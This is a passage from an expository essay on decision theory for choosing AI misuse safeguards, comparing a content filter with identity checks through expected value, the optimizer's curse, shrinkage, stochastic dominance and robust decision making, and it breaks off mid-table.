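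Suppose a treatment's average advantage is 1 unit and the uncertainty follows a normal distribution. The penalty is small at a standard deviation of 1, halves the advantage at 2.3 and wipes it out at 3.6. For each treatment that passes this step, the analysts add expected loss to its shortfall from the best treatment, and they recommend the treatment only if the total is below the smallest difference that matters clinically.

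Ades and colleagues tested the rule on ten analyses, each comparing 5 to 41 treatments, from guidelines by NICE, which advises England's health service on treatments. Ordinary expected value would select between 2 and 14 treatments per analysis if it accepted those within the same margin of the best. The adjusted rule, with its penalty, would select up to three fewer, with a median of two. For giving up smoking, the number fell from six to four. The top treatment was the same under both rules in all ten analyses.

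They also tested a rule from the GRADE Working Group, which sets standards for medical guidelines. This rule recommends a treatment only if it beats the standard one by a set margin with high probability, usually 97.5%. In three of the ten analyses, it left out the treatment with the highest expected value. Claxton's argument against significance tests applies to this rule too.

Ades and colleagues are still studying how to extend their method to net benefit, but the arithmetic is easy to apply to the two safeguards. With the filter as the standard, the checks have an expected advantage of $946 million. Subtracting their expected loss of $182 million leaves $764 million, so the checks still rank above the filter.

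The penalty in effect counts every loss relative to the standard twice, which favours whichever option is the standard. The checks can replace the filter as the standard only if the probability of the severe state is above 12%, and the filter can replace the checks only if it is below 3.3%. Between those figures, the developer should, under this rule, keep whichever safeguard it already has. This conflicts with Claxton's premise that current practice deserves no special treatment, and nothing in the rule justifies making the existing safeguard harder to replace.

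### What a report on safeguards should show

A developer that follows this view should report each safeguard's expected cost, expected risk removed and expected net benefit, the incremental ratios between competing safeguards, and the expected loss from each choice. If it reports the probability that each safeguard is best, it should show this on a frontier, or at least beside the expected net benefits, so that readers don't mistake the safeguard most likely to be best for the recommended one. If people dispute an important input, such as the chance of the severe state, the developer should report results for several values of it.

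| | 3% chance of severe state | 10% | 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filter, expected net benefit | $601M | $698M | $974M |
| Identity checks, expected net benefit | $462M | $840M | $1,920M |
| Probability that the checks are best | 3% | 10% | 30% |
| Expected loss from choosing the filter | $113M | $376M | $1,128M |
| Expected loss from choosing the checks | $252M | $234M | $182M |

In the middle column the filter is best with probability 90%, and the developer should still install the checks.

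Such a report need not take long to produce. In *A pilot study on the use of decision theory*, Claxton, Ginnelly and colleagues (2004) built models and ran simulations for the British health service on four medical questions, including screening for an eye disease and breathing therapy for asthma. Each question took about six weeks of one researcher's time. However, they had published medical evidence to work from, and an AI developer would probably have to spend more of its time getting estimates from experts.

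### Whether catastrophe calls for risk aversion

The comparison of 100 choices assumed that the choices were unrelated, so that good and bad luck averaged out. Ades and colleagues note that ignoring risk is usually considered appropriate for a body that makes many decisions, such as a national health payer. They think risk aversion can be justified for one-time decisions, or when individuals bear losses that can't be transferred to others. Catastrophic misuse of AI fits these cases better. If the severe state is real, it may be real for every developer at once, and the losses won't average out. A critic can therefore argue that a rule suited to routine medical purchases gives too little weight to the risk of mass death.

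Defenders of expected value can reply that risk aversion belongs in the objective. In *Positive tails and normative dogs*, a 2018 response to the economist Charles Manski, Claxton says that an agreed social objective could include elements of risk aversion. The decision-maker would then maximise the expected value of that objective. Suppose the chance of the severe state is 5% and each death averted is valued at $10 million. The filter then has the higher expected net benefit, at $629 million against $570 million for the checks. If the developer counts deaths in the severe state double, because they would come as a catastrophe, the ranking reverses, with $870 million for the checks and $736 million for the filter. Readers can see how much extra weight those deaths were given.

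The developer also has to be clear about which risk it wants to avoid. A penalty on uncertain net benefit would count in the filter's favour, because the filter's net benefit varies much less between the two states than the checks' does. But with the filter, 24 people a year still die in the ordinary state and 786 in the severe state, compared with 40 and 400 with the checks. A developer that most wants to avoid catastrophe should therefore favour the checks.

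This reply works as long as people can agree on the objective. It doesn't help them decide whether a death in a catastrophe should count the same as any other death, twice as much or ten times as much.

### Whether the probabilities are invented

The other main objection is that the 30% is made up, so multiplying it by $5,700 million gives a made-up answer that looks precise. The problem extends to more elaborate models, because a simulation can vary only what its designers thought to include. Stevenson, Tappenden and Squires, in *Uncertainty within pharmaceutical funding decisions*, warn of underestimating the true uncertainty around health care investments, even though health care models usually have clinical evidence behind them.

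Claxton accepts in *Positive tails and normative dogs* that the probabilities are subjective and that any account of the uncertainty will be partial and disputed. He replies that judgement is unavoidable and that people who decide on others' behalf should make their judgements openly. If a developer wants the highest expected net benefit and installs the filter but refuses to name a probability, it has still acted as if the chance of the severe state were below 6.5%.

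Claxton makes the same point about Manski's proposal to use minimax regret, which means choosing the option whose largest possible regret is smallest. In the cases they discuss, where evidence gives only an upper and a lower bound for an unknown quantity, minimax regret leads to the same choice as assuming the midpoint. The decision-maker has in effect treated every value between the bounds as equally likely, which may be a worse guess than one made deliberately. A critic could answer that Manski's rule has its own rationale and isn't an expected-value calculation just because it leads to the same choice in such cases.

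A precise probability is often unnecessary. The developer's 30% could fall to 10% without changing the choice, because both are above 6.5%. But the colleague's 3% is below it, so their disagreement does change the ranking. If the developer thinks the two estimates are equally likely to be right, the standard expected-value approach is to use their average, 16.5%, which favors installing the checks. Expected net benefit rises linearly with the probability, so only the average matters, not how far apart the estimates are.

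Critics see this as the method's flaw, because it treats two guesses as a measurement. Some applied researchers decline to take this step. *Deriving a Deployment Threshold for Benefit and Harm in Clinical AI* examines when hospitals should deploy an AI tool, and puts no probability distribution on how common the relevant cases will be, because no data identify one. Instead, it calculates a reversal point and recommends local measurement to find out which side of that point a hospital is on. A hospital can do this by counting its patients, but the developer and the colleague have no comparable way to find out whether the chance of the severe state is above 6.5%. They can therefore use expected value to identify what they disagree about, but not to determine who is right.

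## The view that estimates must be corrected before ranking

Even if every estimate is right on average, a safeguard whose benefits the developer has overestimated is more likely to top an expected-value ranking than one whose benefits it has underestimated, so the top-ranked safeguard usually provides less benefit than estimated. On this view, the developer should adjust each estimate for its unreliability before ranking the safeguards.

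### The optimizer's curse

James Smith and Robert Winkler named this effect the optimizer's curse in a 2006 paper in *Management Science*. Suppose ten safeguards each avert 50 deaths a year, and a developer estimates each one separately, with errors that average zero and have a standard deviation of 20. The highest of the ten estimates will be too high by 1.54 standard deviations on average, which puts it at about 81 (50 + 1.54 × 20). The developer will therefore expect the top-ranked safeguard to avert about 81 deaths a year when it actually averts 50, even though none of the estimates was biased.

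*Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2019) gives a short proof for the general case. The developer chooses the safeguard with the highest estimate, so that estimate is at least as high as the one for the truly best safeguard. The chosen safeguard's true value is no higher than the best one's, so its error (estimate minus true value) is at least as large. The best safeguard's error averages zero, so the chosen safeguard's error averages zero or more.

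The curse is weaker when the true values are far apart, because errors are then less likely to determine which option ranks first. Smith and Winkler (2007) correct their original simulation of this in *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"*. For three options whose true values are one standard deviation apart, the highest estimate is too high by 0.54 standard deviations on average, not the 0.22 they first printed. The best option has the highest estimate 73% of the time.

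The safeguard with the highest estimate may perform worse than estimated and still be the right choice. If all the estimates are equally reliable and the developer knows nothing else that separates the safeguards, it remains the best choice, and the developer needs a correction only to judge whether it is worth its cost. Correction can change the ranking when some estimates are much noisier than others.

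### Shrinking the estimates

Smith and Winkler's remedy is to combine each estimate with a prior, a probability distribution for how much risk such a safeguard removes, formed before seeing the estimate. If the prior and the errors are both normally distributed,

corrected estimate = prior mean + *w* × (estimate − prior mean)

*w* = (prior standard deviation)² ÷ [(prior standard deviation)² + (standard error)²]

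Statisticians call this correction shrinkage, because it pulls every estimate towards the prior mean and moves the noisy ones furthest. For example, the prior might have a mean of 50 deaths averted and a standard deviation of 20.

| | New safeguard | Well-tested safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated deaths averted | 80 | 65 |
| Standard error | 40 | 10 |
| Weight *w* | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Corrected estimate | 56 | 62 |

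The new safeguard ranks first before the correction and second after it. To stay first, it would have needed an estimate above 110.

In *The best cause will disappoint you*, the blogger titotal simulated a choice among 30 charitable programmes, half of them well tested and half speculative. The true effects in both halves came from the same distribution, but the errors were four times as large for the speculative half. The top speculative programme had a higher estimate than the top well-tested one in 93% of runs, but was usually worse. Always funding the top well-tested programme saved nearly twice as many lives as following the raw estimates. After shrinkage, the well-tested programme ranked higher in 90% of runs, and the higher-ranked programme was the better one in 75%. These results depend on the assumption that speculative programmes are no better on average than well-tested ones.

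Shrinkage can also reverse the ranking of the content filter and the identity checks. Their expected net benefits were $974 million and $1,920 million a year. Suppose the developer's prior for any safeguard has a mean of $500 million and a standard deviation of $500 million. Suppose the standard error is $500 million for the filter and $1,500 million for the checks, whose value depends much more on the severe state. The weights are then 0.5 and 0.1, and the corrected figures are $737 million for the filter and $642 million for the checks.

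### Where false winners come from

Ranking by cost per death averted makes the curse worse when a safeguard's effect is close to zero, because a small error is then large relative to the effect. Suppose that ten minor add-ons each cost $2 million a year and avert 0.5 deaths, so that their true cost is $4 million per death averted, and that each estimate of deaths averted has a standard error of 0.5. On average, the highest of the ten estimates will be about 1.27 deaths averted, or under $1.6 million per death averted. That add-on would rank above the filter, which costs $2.63 million per death averted in the ordinary state. If the ranking instead used net benefit, at $10 million per death averted, the same add-on would appear to be worth about $11 million, compared with $560 million for the filter.

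About one in six add-ons will have an estimate below zero. This makes their cost per death averted negative, so a spreadsheet that sorts from lowest to highest will put them first.

New safeguards that only their makers have tested are the most likely to rank first by mistake. They have been through few tests, so the errors in their estimates are large, and their makers may have tuned them on the same attacks used to measure them. Suppose a developer tries 50 versions of a filter, each of which truly stops 70% of attacks, and scores each version on 200 attack prompts. If the errors are independent, the highest-scoring version will score about 77% on average, but it will stop only 70% of new attacks.

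Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, study this problem in the tuning of prompts for language models. In their method, the developer first fixes a shortlist of candidates, then repeatedly splits a separate pool of test items in two. One part is used to choose among the candidates and the other to score the choice. In experiments with eleven open-weight models, using this method sometimes changed the conclusion about whether the tuned version was better than the default.

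Makers' tests can also be biased in the makers' favour, as a case from charity shows. In 2022 GiveWell, which directs donations to programmes it considers cost-effective, granted about $65 million for dispensers of chlorine to treat drinking water. According to GiveWell's *Looking Back to Give Better* (2026), only about a third as many people used the dispensers as it had estimated. This emerged after a separate study in Kenya found much less chlorination than the charity running the dispensers had found in its routine monitoring. GiveWell also underestimated a programme of cash incentives for vaccination, which turned out to be about twice as cost-effective as expected. Shrinkage doesn't remove a bias in the makers' favour, because the formula assumes that errors average zero. The developer would also have to subtract the usual gap between makers' results and independent ones.

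Even without tuning or bias, the top score in a large comparison is likely to be too high. Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, measured this on public leaderboards of AI models. They drew smaller random samples of a benchmark's tasks, ranked the models again on each sample, and recorded how far the winner's score on that sample exceeded its score on the full set. Rescaling this gap gives a correction that needs no prior. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software tasks, the two tied leaders scored 79.2%, which Xu and colleagues estimate is 0.9 percentage points too high. Seven of the 13 rises in the top score during 2025 were smaller than that. In a check across 14 benchmarks, they ranked the models on half the tasks and scored them on the other half. The correction cut the average error in the winner's score from 2.38 points to 0.73.

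A developer could use the same method on several filters tested against the same attack prompts. However, it corrects only for luck in which prompts the test includes, and can't show whether real attackers use methods the test left out. The correction is also calculated for a place in the ranking rather than for a particular filter, so it lowers the top score without identifying a better filter. *Valuing Winners* (2026), which studies randomised experiments, finds more generally that the right correction depends on the decision-maker's aim, such as accurately forecasting how the chosen option will perform.

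### The debate among charity evaluators

In GiveWell's *Why we can't take expected value estimates literally (even when they're unbiased)* (2011), co-founder Holden Karnofsky argues that a restaurant with three reviews averaging 5 stars shouldn't outrank one with 200 reviews averaging 4.75. The beer-rating site BeerAdvocate adds ten imaginary reviews to each beer's ratings, all at the site's average, which was 3.66 at the time. Its formula would give the first restaurant 3.97 and the second 4.70.

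Karnofsky uses shrinkage to argue against acting on extravagant claims. If the prior has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and an estimate *X* has a standard error equal to *X*, the corrected estimate is *X* ÷ (*X*² + 1). A claim of 10 then shrinks to about 0.1 and a claim of 100 to about 0.01, so the bigger claim counts for less. Reducing both claims by 99% would still leave the bigger one ten times as large.

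If this is right, it counts heavily against safeguards justified mainly by a rough estimate of some enormous harm. The philosopher Toby Ord replied in the comments that he agreed with correcting estimates, but that the normal and lognormal priors Karnofsky used don't fit every case. Under a prior that gives more probability to extreme values, a large estimate can shrink much less. Ord also pointed out that Karnofsky was criticizing badly calculated expected values, since a correct calculation already includes the prior. On that reading, a supporter of expected value can accept the correction in full.

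Karnofsky doubted that people could usually write the prior down and preferred to rely on an openly stated intuition. Luke Muehlhauser was more optimistic and called the solution "rather straightforward" in *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*.

Christian Smith, who had worked on GiveWell's cost-effectiveness models, disagreed in Coverage Critic's *The Optimizer's Curse & Wrong-Way Reductions* (2019). Smith accepts the correction for organisations that have long records of their predictions and the measured results. Most donors have no such records, and Smith thinks that inventing a prior replaces a hard problem with a harder one. To show how little such numbers can mean, Smith guesses the chance that someone will develop computer emulations of whole brains within Smith's lifetime, first at 1 in 10,000, then at 1 in 100, and finally at 1 in 1,000 as a compromise.

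One reply is that leaving the estimates alone also amounts to choosing a prior. It gives every estimate a weight of 1, which makes sense only if the errors are negligible or the prior is so wide that almost any effect is as plausible as any other. Ranking by intuition doesn't help either because, as titotal points out, gut feelings also contain errors, so the option that feels best is likely to disappoint too. These replies show that a developer can't avoid the problem, but they don't supply the missing prior.

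GiveWell corrects the inputs to its cost-effectiveness models. Adam Salisbury (2023), in *How We Plan to Approach Uncertainty in Our Cost-Effectiveness Models*, explains that GiveWell cuts the main trial result on deworming children by 87%, because nobody has replicated it and it looks implausibly large. GiveWell makes little or no adjustment to the stronger evidence on seasonal malaria drugs. Salisbury thinks people have better intuitions about a single input, such as the effect of deworming on adult income, than about a final cost-effectiveness figure.

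Noah Haber proposed that GiveWell rank programmes by a pessimistic figure, such as the 20th percentile of each estimate. Salisbury replies that this would penalise uncertainty twice, because the inputs already include a correction. Suppose that, after correction, one safeguard averts 70 deaths on average with a standard deviation of 20, and another averts 60 with a standard deviation of 5. The 20th percentiles are about 53 and 56, so Haber's rule would rank the second safeguard higher, even though it averts ten fewer deaths on average.

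Evaluators who correct inputs one by one can easily do so inconsistently. Salisbury found that GiveWell had reduced the estimated benefit of bed nets by 59% in Chad and 14% in neighbouring Nigeria to allow for insecticide resistance, based largely on noisy tests. Salisbury also concedes that GiveWell can't tell whether its corrections make its estimates more accurate, because it rarely observes the true values.

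### Which prior, and from which safeguards

The two safeguards estimated at 80 and 65 change places again under other plausible priors.

| Prior mean | Prior standard deviation | New safeguard, corrected | Well-tested safeguard, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 20 | 56 | 62 |
| 50 | 40 | 65 | 64 |
| 70 | 20 | 72 | 66 |

The new safeguard ranks first if the prior standard deviation is above about 37, or if the prior mean is above 60. The correction is meant to make the ranking more reliable, but it adds two more assumptions, the prior's mean and standard deviation, and changing either can reverse the ranking.

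The prior mean depends on the reference class, the set of earlier cases with which the developer compares the safeguard. For a new content filter, this could be earlier filters, all AI safeguards or security measures in general. The usual formula also assumes that an estimate's precision is unrelated to the true effect, which *Empirical Bayes When Estimation Precision Predicts Parameters* (2022) calls prior independence. New safeguards could easily violate this assumption, because their estimates are less precise after less testing, but they may also work better if their designers have fixed the faults of older ones. Shrinking their estimates towards the old average would then understate the improvement.

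A developer can try to estimate the prior from the safeguards' own estimates, using a hierarchical model. *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a post on a Columbia University statistics blog, notes that two separate papers on the problem used this approach. The spread of the estimates comes partly from real differences and partly from error, so subtracting the error variance leaves the prior variance. If ten estimates have a standard deviation of 22 and each has a standard error of 20, the prior standard deviation is √(22² − 20²), or about 9. But with only ten estimates, a 95% confidence interval for it runs from 0 to about 35, so the weight *w* could be anything from 0 to 0.75.

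Technology companies that run many experiments can correct their estimates more easily because they have past results to draw on. In *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage*, Mudd, Zaidi and colleagues (2026) correct the results of online experiments at Meta with priors estimated from many earlier experiments. No AI developer has a comparable record of deaths averted by safeguards.

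Correlated errors complicate the correction further. A mistake about the base rate that raises all the estimates together affects their ranking less than a mistake in only one of them. If the errors in the ten equal safeguards' estimates have a correlation of 0.75, the highest estimate averages about 65 instead of 81, and a correction that assumes independent errors will overcorrect.

If the chance of the severe state is the only doubtful input, correcting the net benefits of the filter and the checks separately gives contradictory results. The filter's corrected net benefit of $737 million implies that this chance is about 13%, while the checks' $642 million implies about 6%. The developer should instead correct the probability itself and recalculate both net benefits. The checks will rank first if the corrected probability is above 6.5%. This supports GiveWell's practice of correcting inputs,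 though the developer still needs a prior for the chance of the severe state.

Other inputs are easier to correct. The filter's maker estimates that a novice has a 0.1 probability of bypassing it, and testers can compare such claims with independent tests of earlier filters. If the developer gives equal weight to the maker's figure and the average bypass rate for earlier filters, the corrected probability can be at most 0.55, even if novices bypassed every earlier filter every time. In the ordinary state, the filter loses first place on cost per death averted only if that probability is above 0.55, so at that weight the developer can keep it first without settling on a reference class.

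## The view that only dominance justifies a ranking

Two people can agree on every estimate and probability and still rank safeguards differently because one cares more about avoiding catastrophes. Supporters of the dominance view think a developer or regulator should rank one safeguard above another only if every decision-maker in some broad class would do the same, a relation economists call stochastic dominance. If neither safeguard dominates the other, supporters leave them unranked.

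The view suits a regulator, who chooses on behalf of people with different attitudes to risk. An expected-value ranking gives the thousandth death in a year the same weight as the first. Doubling the weight on deaths in the severe state can reverse the order of the content filter and the identity checks. A ranking based on dominance holds for every weight that the chosen class of decision-makers would accept, so nobody has to choose a single weight.

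Tarsney (2018), in *Exceeding Expectations*, proposes that an option is rationally permissible if and only if no available alternative stochastically dominates it. It is nearly uncontroversial that dominated options are impermissible, and even the main rivals to standard expected-utility theory rule them out. Whatever level of outcome someone hopes to reach, the dominating option is at least as likely to reach it, so it is hard to see what reason they could give for choosing the dominated one. The claim that every undominated option is permissible is bolder.

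### Three kinds of dominance

One option statewise dominates another if it is at least as good in every state of the world and better in at least one. This test needs no probabilities. Neither safeguard dominates the other, because the filter is better in the ordinary state and the checks are better in the severe state.

First-order dominance compares the chances of reaching each level of outcome, whichever state produces it. Tarsney's example is a choice between two tickets on a fair coin. One pays $1 on heads and the other pays $2 on tails. The tails ticket doesn't statewise dominate, since it pays nothing on heads, but it gives the same chance of winning at least $1 and a better chance of winning $2. To test for first-order dominance, let *F*(*t*) be the probability that the first option yields *t* or less, and *G*(*t*) the same probability for the second. These are their cumulative distributions.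 The first option dominates if

*F*(*t*) ≤ *G*(*t*) for every *t*, with a strict inequality for at least one *t*

Everyone who prefers more to less will then rank it at least as high.

Second-order dominance asks for agreement only among people who are also risk-averse or risk-neutral, meaning that they value each further unit no more than the one before. The test uses the area under each curve:

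area under *F* up to *t* ≤ area under *G* up to *t*, for every *t*, again with a strict inequality somewhere

Economists developed these tests in Hadar and Russell's *Rules for ordering uncertain prospects* (1969), Hanoch and Levy's *The Efficiency Analysis of Choices Involving Risk* (1969) and Rothschild and Stiglitz's *Increasing Risk* (1970). Rothschild and Stiglitz showed that three definitions of "riskier" are equivalent for two options with the same average: the riskier option has the same distribution as the other plus noise, it can be reached from the other by moving probability from the centre to the tails, and no risk-averse person prefers it. Comparing variances can't replace the test, because an option can have a higher variance without meeting these conditions.

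### Harm removed and harm remaining

Suppose the chance of the severe state is 30% and the developer applies the tests to deaths averted. The filter averts 76 or 214 deaths, and the checks avert 60 or 600. Neither dominates at first order, because the filter always averts at least 76 deaths but only the checks can avert 600. Neither dominates at second order either. The filter fails that test because it averts fewer deaths on average. The checks fail it because their worst result is lower, so a sufficiently cautious person would prefer the filter.

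The answer changes if the developer counts the deaths that remain. The filter leaves 24 or 786 deaths a year, and the checks leave 40 or 400. There is still no first-order dominance. A regulator who only wanted to keep deaths below 30 a year would choose the filter, which does so 70% of the time, and one who only wanted to keep them below 500 would choose the checks.

For harms, the second-order test compares safeguards by the average number of deaths in excess of a threshold, counting zero when deaths fall below it. To dominate another safeguard, a safeguard must have an average at least as low at every threshold.

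| Threshold, deaths a year | Filter, average deaths above it | Identity checks, average deaths above it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 252.6 | 148.0 |
| 24 | 228.6 | 124.0 |
| 40 | 223.8 | 108.0 |
| 400 | 115.8 | 0 |
| 786 | 0 | 0 |

Both averages change linearly between these thresholds, so the checks are never worse. This means they dominate at second order, so everyone who minds each further death at least as much as the one before should prefer them.

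Two changes turn the filter's outcomes into those of the checks. The first raises deaths in the ordinary state from 24 to 40 and lowers deaths in the severe state from 786 to about 749. This keeps the average at 252.6 and narrows the spread, which no risk-averse person would object to. The second lowers deaths in the severe state further, to 400, which everyone would welcome.

Adding cost doesn't change the result. At $10 million per death, the filter's cost is equivalent to 20 deaths and the checks' cost to 30. The totals are then 44 or 806 for the filter and 70 or 430 for the checks. The checks are worse by 26 with 70% probability and better by 376 with 30% probability, and they still have the better worst case, so they still dominate at second order.

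The measure matters because each safeguard's effect depends on the size of the threat. The number of deaths averted varies nearly four times as much between the two states with the checks as with the filter. But the number of deaths that remain varies less than half as much with the checks, because they avert the most deaths when the threat is largest. Home insurance works the same way. Considered alone, a policy is a gamble that usually pays nothing and occasionally pays a large sum, but it makes the owner's wealth vary less because it pays when the house burns down.

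First-order dominance can also depend on the measure. Suppose the person choosing between the coin tickets already has a separate bet that pays $2 on tails. Their total winnings would be $1 or $2 with the heads ticket and $0 or $4 with the tails ticket, so neither ticket dominates the other when total winnings are compared.

A developer that fears a large number of deaths should rank safeguards by harm remaining rather than harm removed. Expected value gives the same ranking on both measures, because average harm remaining is the average threat minus average harm removed. Only people who care about more than the average need to choose between them.

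The deaths in each state are averages, and the actual toll would vary from year to year. If successful attacks arrive at random and the number of people each one kills follows the same distribution whoever carries it out, the dominance in deaths still holds when this variation is included. If the attacks that pass one safeguard tend to be larger, the developer has to run the test again on the full distributions, which are hard to estimate when harm is heavy-tailed.

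Dominance at first or second order also depends on the 30% chance of the severe state. With cost included, the checks dominate at second order whenever that chance is above 6.5%, the same threshold above which they have the higher expected net benefit. Below it, the filter has the better average but the checks have the better worst case, so neither dominates. A colleague who puts the chance at 3% would install the filter on expected value but could not rank the two on this view. Some people would also require dominance under every probability in a plausible set.

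### Almost-dominance

Dominance tests can fail to rank two options because of preferences that hardly anyone has. Leshno and Levy (2002), in *Preferred by "All" and Preferred by "Most" Decision Makers*, compare a 99% chance of a million dollars, and otherwise nothing, with one dollar for certain. Neither dominates, because a person who had no use for more than a dollar would take the certain dollar.

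Their remedy is to tolerate a small violation of dominance. The analyst plots both cumulative distributions and divides the area between them where the favoured option is worse by the total area between them. The favoured option almost dominates at first order if this fraction is no more than a chosen limit ε, which must be below one half. For the checks, with cost included and a 30% chance of the severe state, the area where they are worse is 18.2 and the remaining area is 112.8, so the violation is 18.2 ÷ 131, or 13.9%. The fraction is the same whether the measure is net benefit or harm remaining plus cost, so almost-dominance ranks the checks first even on the measure where full dominance failed.

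Setting the limit ε at 13.9% excludes anyone who counts a unit of harm at one level of total harm more than about 6.2 times as much as a unit at another. Everyone else ranks the checks first. As ε approaches one half, only people who count every unit equally remain, and the rule becomes a comparison of expected values.

At a 3% chance of the severe state, the filter almost dominates if the developer sets ε at 31% or more. That excludes anyone who weights losses in the severe state more than about 2.2 times as heavily as losses in the ordinary state. The preference excluded in the example of the certain dollar is absurd, but the view that deaths in a catastrophe count three times as much as other deaths isn't, and it may be the main reason the regulator is considering safeguards at all. Saying that "most" decision-makers prefer the filter would hide the disagreement that made dominance attractive.

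Leshno and Levy acknowledge that ε is subjective and suggest estimating it by experiment, raising the top prize of one prospect until, say, 95% of subjects choose that prospect. A regulator would have to run such experiments with outcomes measured in deaths instead of money, and would still have to decide whether the other 5% could be overruled.

The second-order version of their rule contained an error. In *Revisiting Almost Second-Degree Stochastic Dominance*, Tzeng, Huang and Shih (2013) gave an example of two prospects that the rule ranks one way but that a person it is meant to cover would rank the other way. They corrected the test by comparing the accumulated areas instead of the curves themselves. *Almost Stochastic Dominance for Most Risk-Averse Decision Makers* proposes another version, on the grounds that the existing ones do not exclude extremely risk-averse people.

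### Large background risks

Many things besides a developer's choice affect how many people die in a year. *Stochastic Dominance Under Independent Noise* (Pomatto, Strack and Tamuz, 2018) proves that if one option has a higher expected value than another, there is always some independent background risk that, when added to both, makes the first option dominate at first order. If the expected values are equal and one option has the lower variance, there is an independent background risk that, when added to both, makes that option dominate at second order.

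Tarsney independently found the same effect and gives an example with lives. A gamble has an equal chance of saving two lives or losing one, and the alternative is to do nothing. Considered alone, neither dominates. Suppose, though, that the number of lives saved by everything else in the world, the background, is uncertain. For any given total, the gamble helps to reach it if the background falls short by up to two lives and the gamble succeeds. It hurts if the background reaches the total with less than one life to spare and the gamble fails. The first range is twice as wide as the second. So if the background's probability density never changes by more than a factor of two over a span of three lives, the gamble gives a better chance of reaching every total and therefore dominates.

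The background uncertainty need not be very large. Tarsney uses a distribution with exponential tails and a 95% chance of lying within 500 lives of its centre. If an option loses one life with probability 50% and saves two with probability *p*, expected value favours it when *p* is above 25%, and dominance requires it when *p* is above about 25.2%. The two rules differ much more for tiny chances of huge gains. If success saves 2,000 lives instead of two, expected value favours the option when *p* is above 0.025%, but dominance requires it only when *p* is above 0.3%.

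These results would greatly strengthen the view if they applied to safeguards, because dominance would then decide nearly every ordinary case. But they require the background to be independent of both the choice and its result, and the obvious way to apply them to the filter and the checks breaks this condition. It treats deaths averted as the result and the threat, 100 or 1,000 deaths, as background, although the same state determines both. Treating them as independent would give some probability to the checks averting 600 deaths in a year when only 100 people were in danger.

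The developer can fix this by including the threat in the result and counting only unrelated deaths, such as those from floods and road accidents, as background. By Tarsney's sufficient condition, the checks then dominate the filter if the background's density changes by less than a factor of 6.2 over any span of 762 deaths. Here 6.2 is the ratio of the two areas, and 762 deaths is the full range of the outcomes. If the background has exponential tails, a 95% chance of lying within about 1,250 deaths of its centre makes it wide enough. Uncertainty about how many people will die worldwide next year is far larger than that.

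Some of the remaining background is probably related to the threat. Whatever makes one company's model dangerous in the hands of skilled attackers may make other companies' models dangerous too, and may speed up medical research. The developer would have to include these effects in the result. If other models also caused 5,000 deaths in the severe state, the independent background would need a range of about 9,500 deaths either side of its centre instead of 1,250. Correlation doesn't make the theorem useless, but it means uncertainty about AI in general can't serve as the background.

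The background's tails also matter. Pomatto and colleagues show that no background with a maximum and minimum can produce dominance unless the options meet further conditions, and that a normal distribution generally has tails that are too thin. Annual deaths are bounded because they can't be negative or exceed the population. With any bounded background, the filter keeps the better best case, so the checks can't strictly dominate at first order, though the violation may be tiny. Tarsney avoids this by taking the background to be all the value in the universe, which has no known limit. That may persuade someone who judges choices partly by the total good in the world. A regulator with a legal duty to limit deaths from AI misuse can reply that road deaths and welfare elsewhere in the universe are outside its remit.

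Even if every condition holds, the theorem shows that the option with the higher expected value dominates under whatever probabilities the decision-maker supplies. For the colleague who puts the severe state at 3%, the filter dominates when the background has exponential tails and a 95% range of about 2,800 deaths either side. The developer and the colleague would then have opposite rankings, and no attitude to risk could overturn either one.

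### What dominance can discard

The usual objection is that dominance seldom ranks one safeguard above another. A safeguard that is better on average but slightly worse in the worst case never passes the second-order test, however much better its average is. Viscusi (1972), in *Extending the Applicability of Stochastic Dominance Decision Rules*, showed the limits of the theory and derived three more useful rules for choices such as public investment in precautions against several diseases. But applying any of them requires constructing a utility function, and regulators turn to dominance partly to avoid having to agree on one.

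Defenders can answer that the tests can still shorten a list. Suppose the developer is also considering two other options. A cheaper filter costs $150 million, and novices bypass it with probability 0.2. A rival identity system costs $350 million, and everyone bypasses it with probability 0.45. The table shows deaths remaining plus cost, converted at $10 million per death.

| Option | Ordinary state | Severe state | 30% chance of severe state | 3% chance of severe state |
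|---|---|---|---|---|
| No new safeguard | 100 | 1,000 | Discard | Discard |
| Rival identity system | 80 | 485 | Discard | Discard |
| Cheaper filter | 47 | 803 | Discard | Keep |
| Filter | 44 | 806 | Discard | Keep |
| Identity checks | 70 | 430 | Keep | Keep |

The developer can discard the first two options without agreeing on any probability, because another option is better in both states. Discarding the two filters requires a 30% chance of the severe state and some agreement that large harms are at least as bad per death as small ones. If that chance is 3%, three options remain, and the developer needs some other reason to choose among them. The filter has the best average of the three.

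Permanently discarding a dominated option is safe only if the developer can install just one safeguard. The checks dominate the filter at 30%, but the two work better together than either does alone. If getting past one safeguard makes an attacker no more likely to get past the other, the total with both installed, including their cost, is about 60 in the ordinary state and 364 in the severe state, compared with 70 and 430 for the checks alone.

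## The view that the choice should hold up across scenarios

Advocates of robust choice think the developer and the colleague should work out the circumstances in which each safeguard would fail, rather than argue over whether the chance of the severe state is 30% or 3%. This is because people with very different forecasts can often agree on those circumstances.

Lempert (2025), in *Supporting Climate-Related Decisions Under Uncertainty*, argues that searching for better predictions can be counterproductive, and sometimes dangerous, on problems such as climate change. A plan fitted closely to one forecast may fail badly if the forecast is wrong. Lempert, Popper and Bankes (2003), in *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years*, call a strategy robust if it performs reasonably well, compared with the alternatives, across a wide range of plausible futures. They note that engineers already work this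 way when they design a bridge to withstand many kinds of storm and earthquake.

### Robust Decision Making

The RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, developed Robust Decision Making, a procedure for finding such strategies. Analysts first agree with the parties on the options, the uncertain factors, the measures of success and a model that connects them. They then run the model for every option in hundreds or even millions of scenarios, each a different set of assumptions, without saying how likely any of them is. Next they search the results for the conditions in which each option fails. Finally, they revise the options to fix those weaknesses and test them again.

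A small version of this analysis can compare the content filter with the identity checks. Suppose that attackers would cause either 100 or 1,000 expected deaths a year, that novices account for 20%, 50% or 80% of them, and that novices bypass the filter 10%, 30% or 50% of the time. The checks have the higher net benefit in 13 of the 18 resulting scenarios. Choosing the wrong safeguard never costs more than $260 million a year in the scenarios with 100 deaths, but it can cost much more in those with 1,000. The table shows the checks' net benefit minus the filter's, in millions of dollars a year.

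| Novices' share of 1,000 deaths | Novices bypass filter 10% of the time | 30% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
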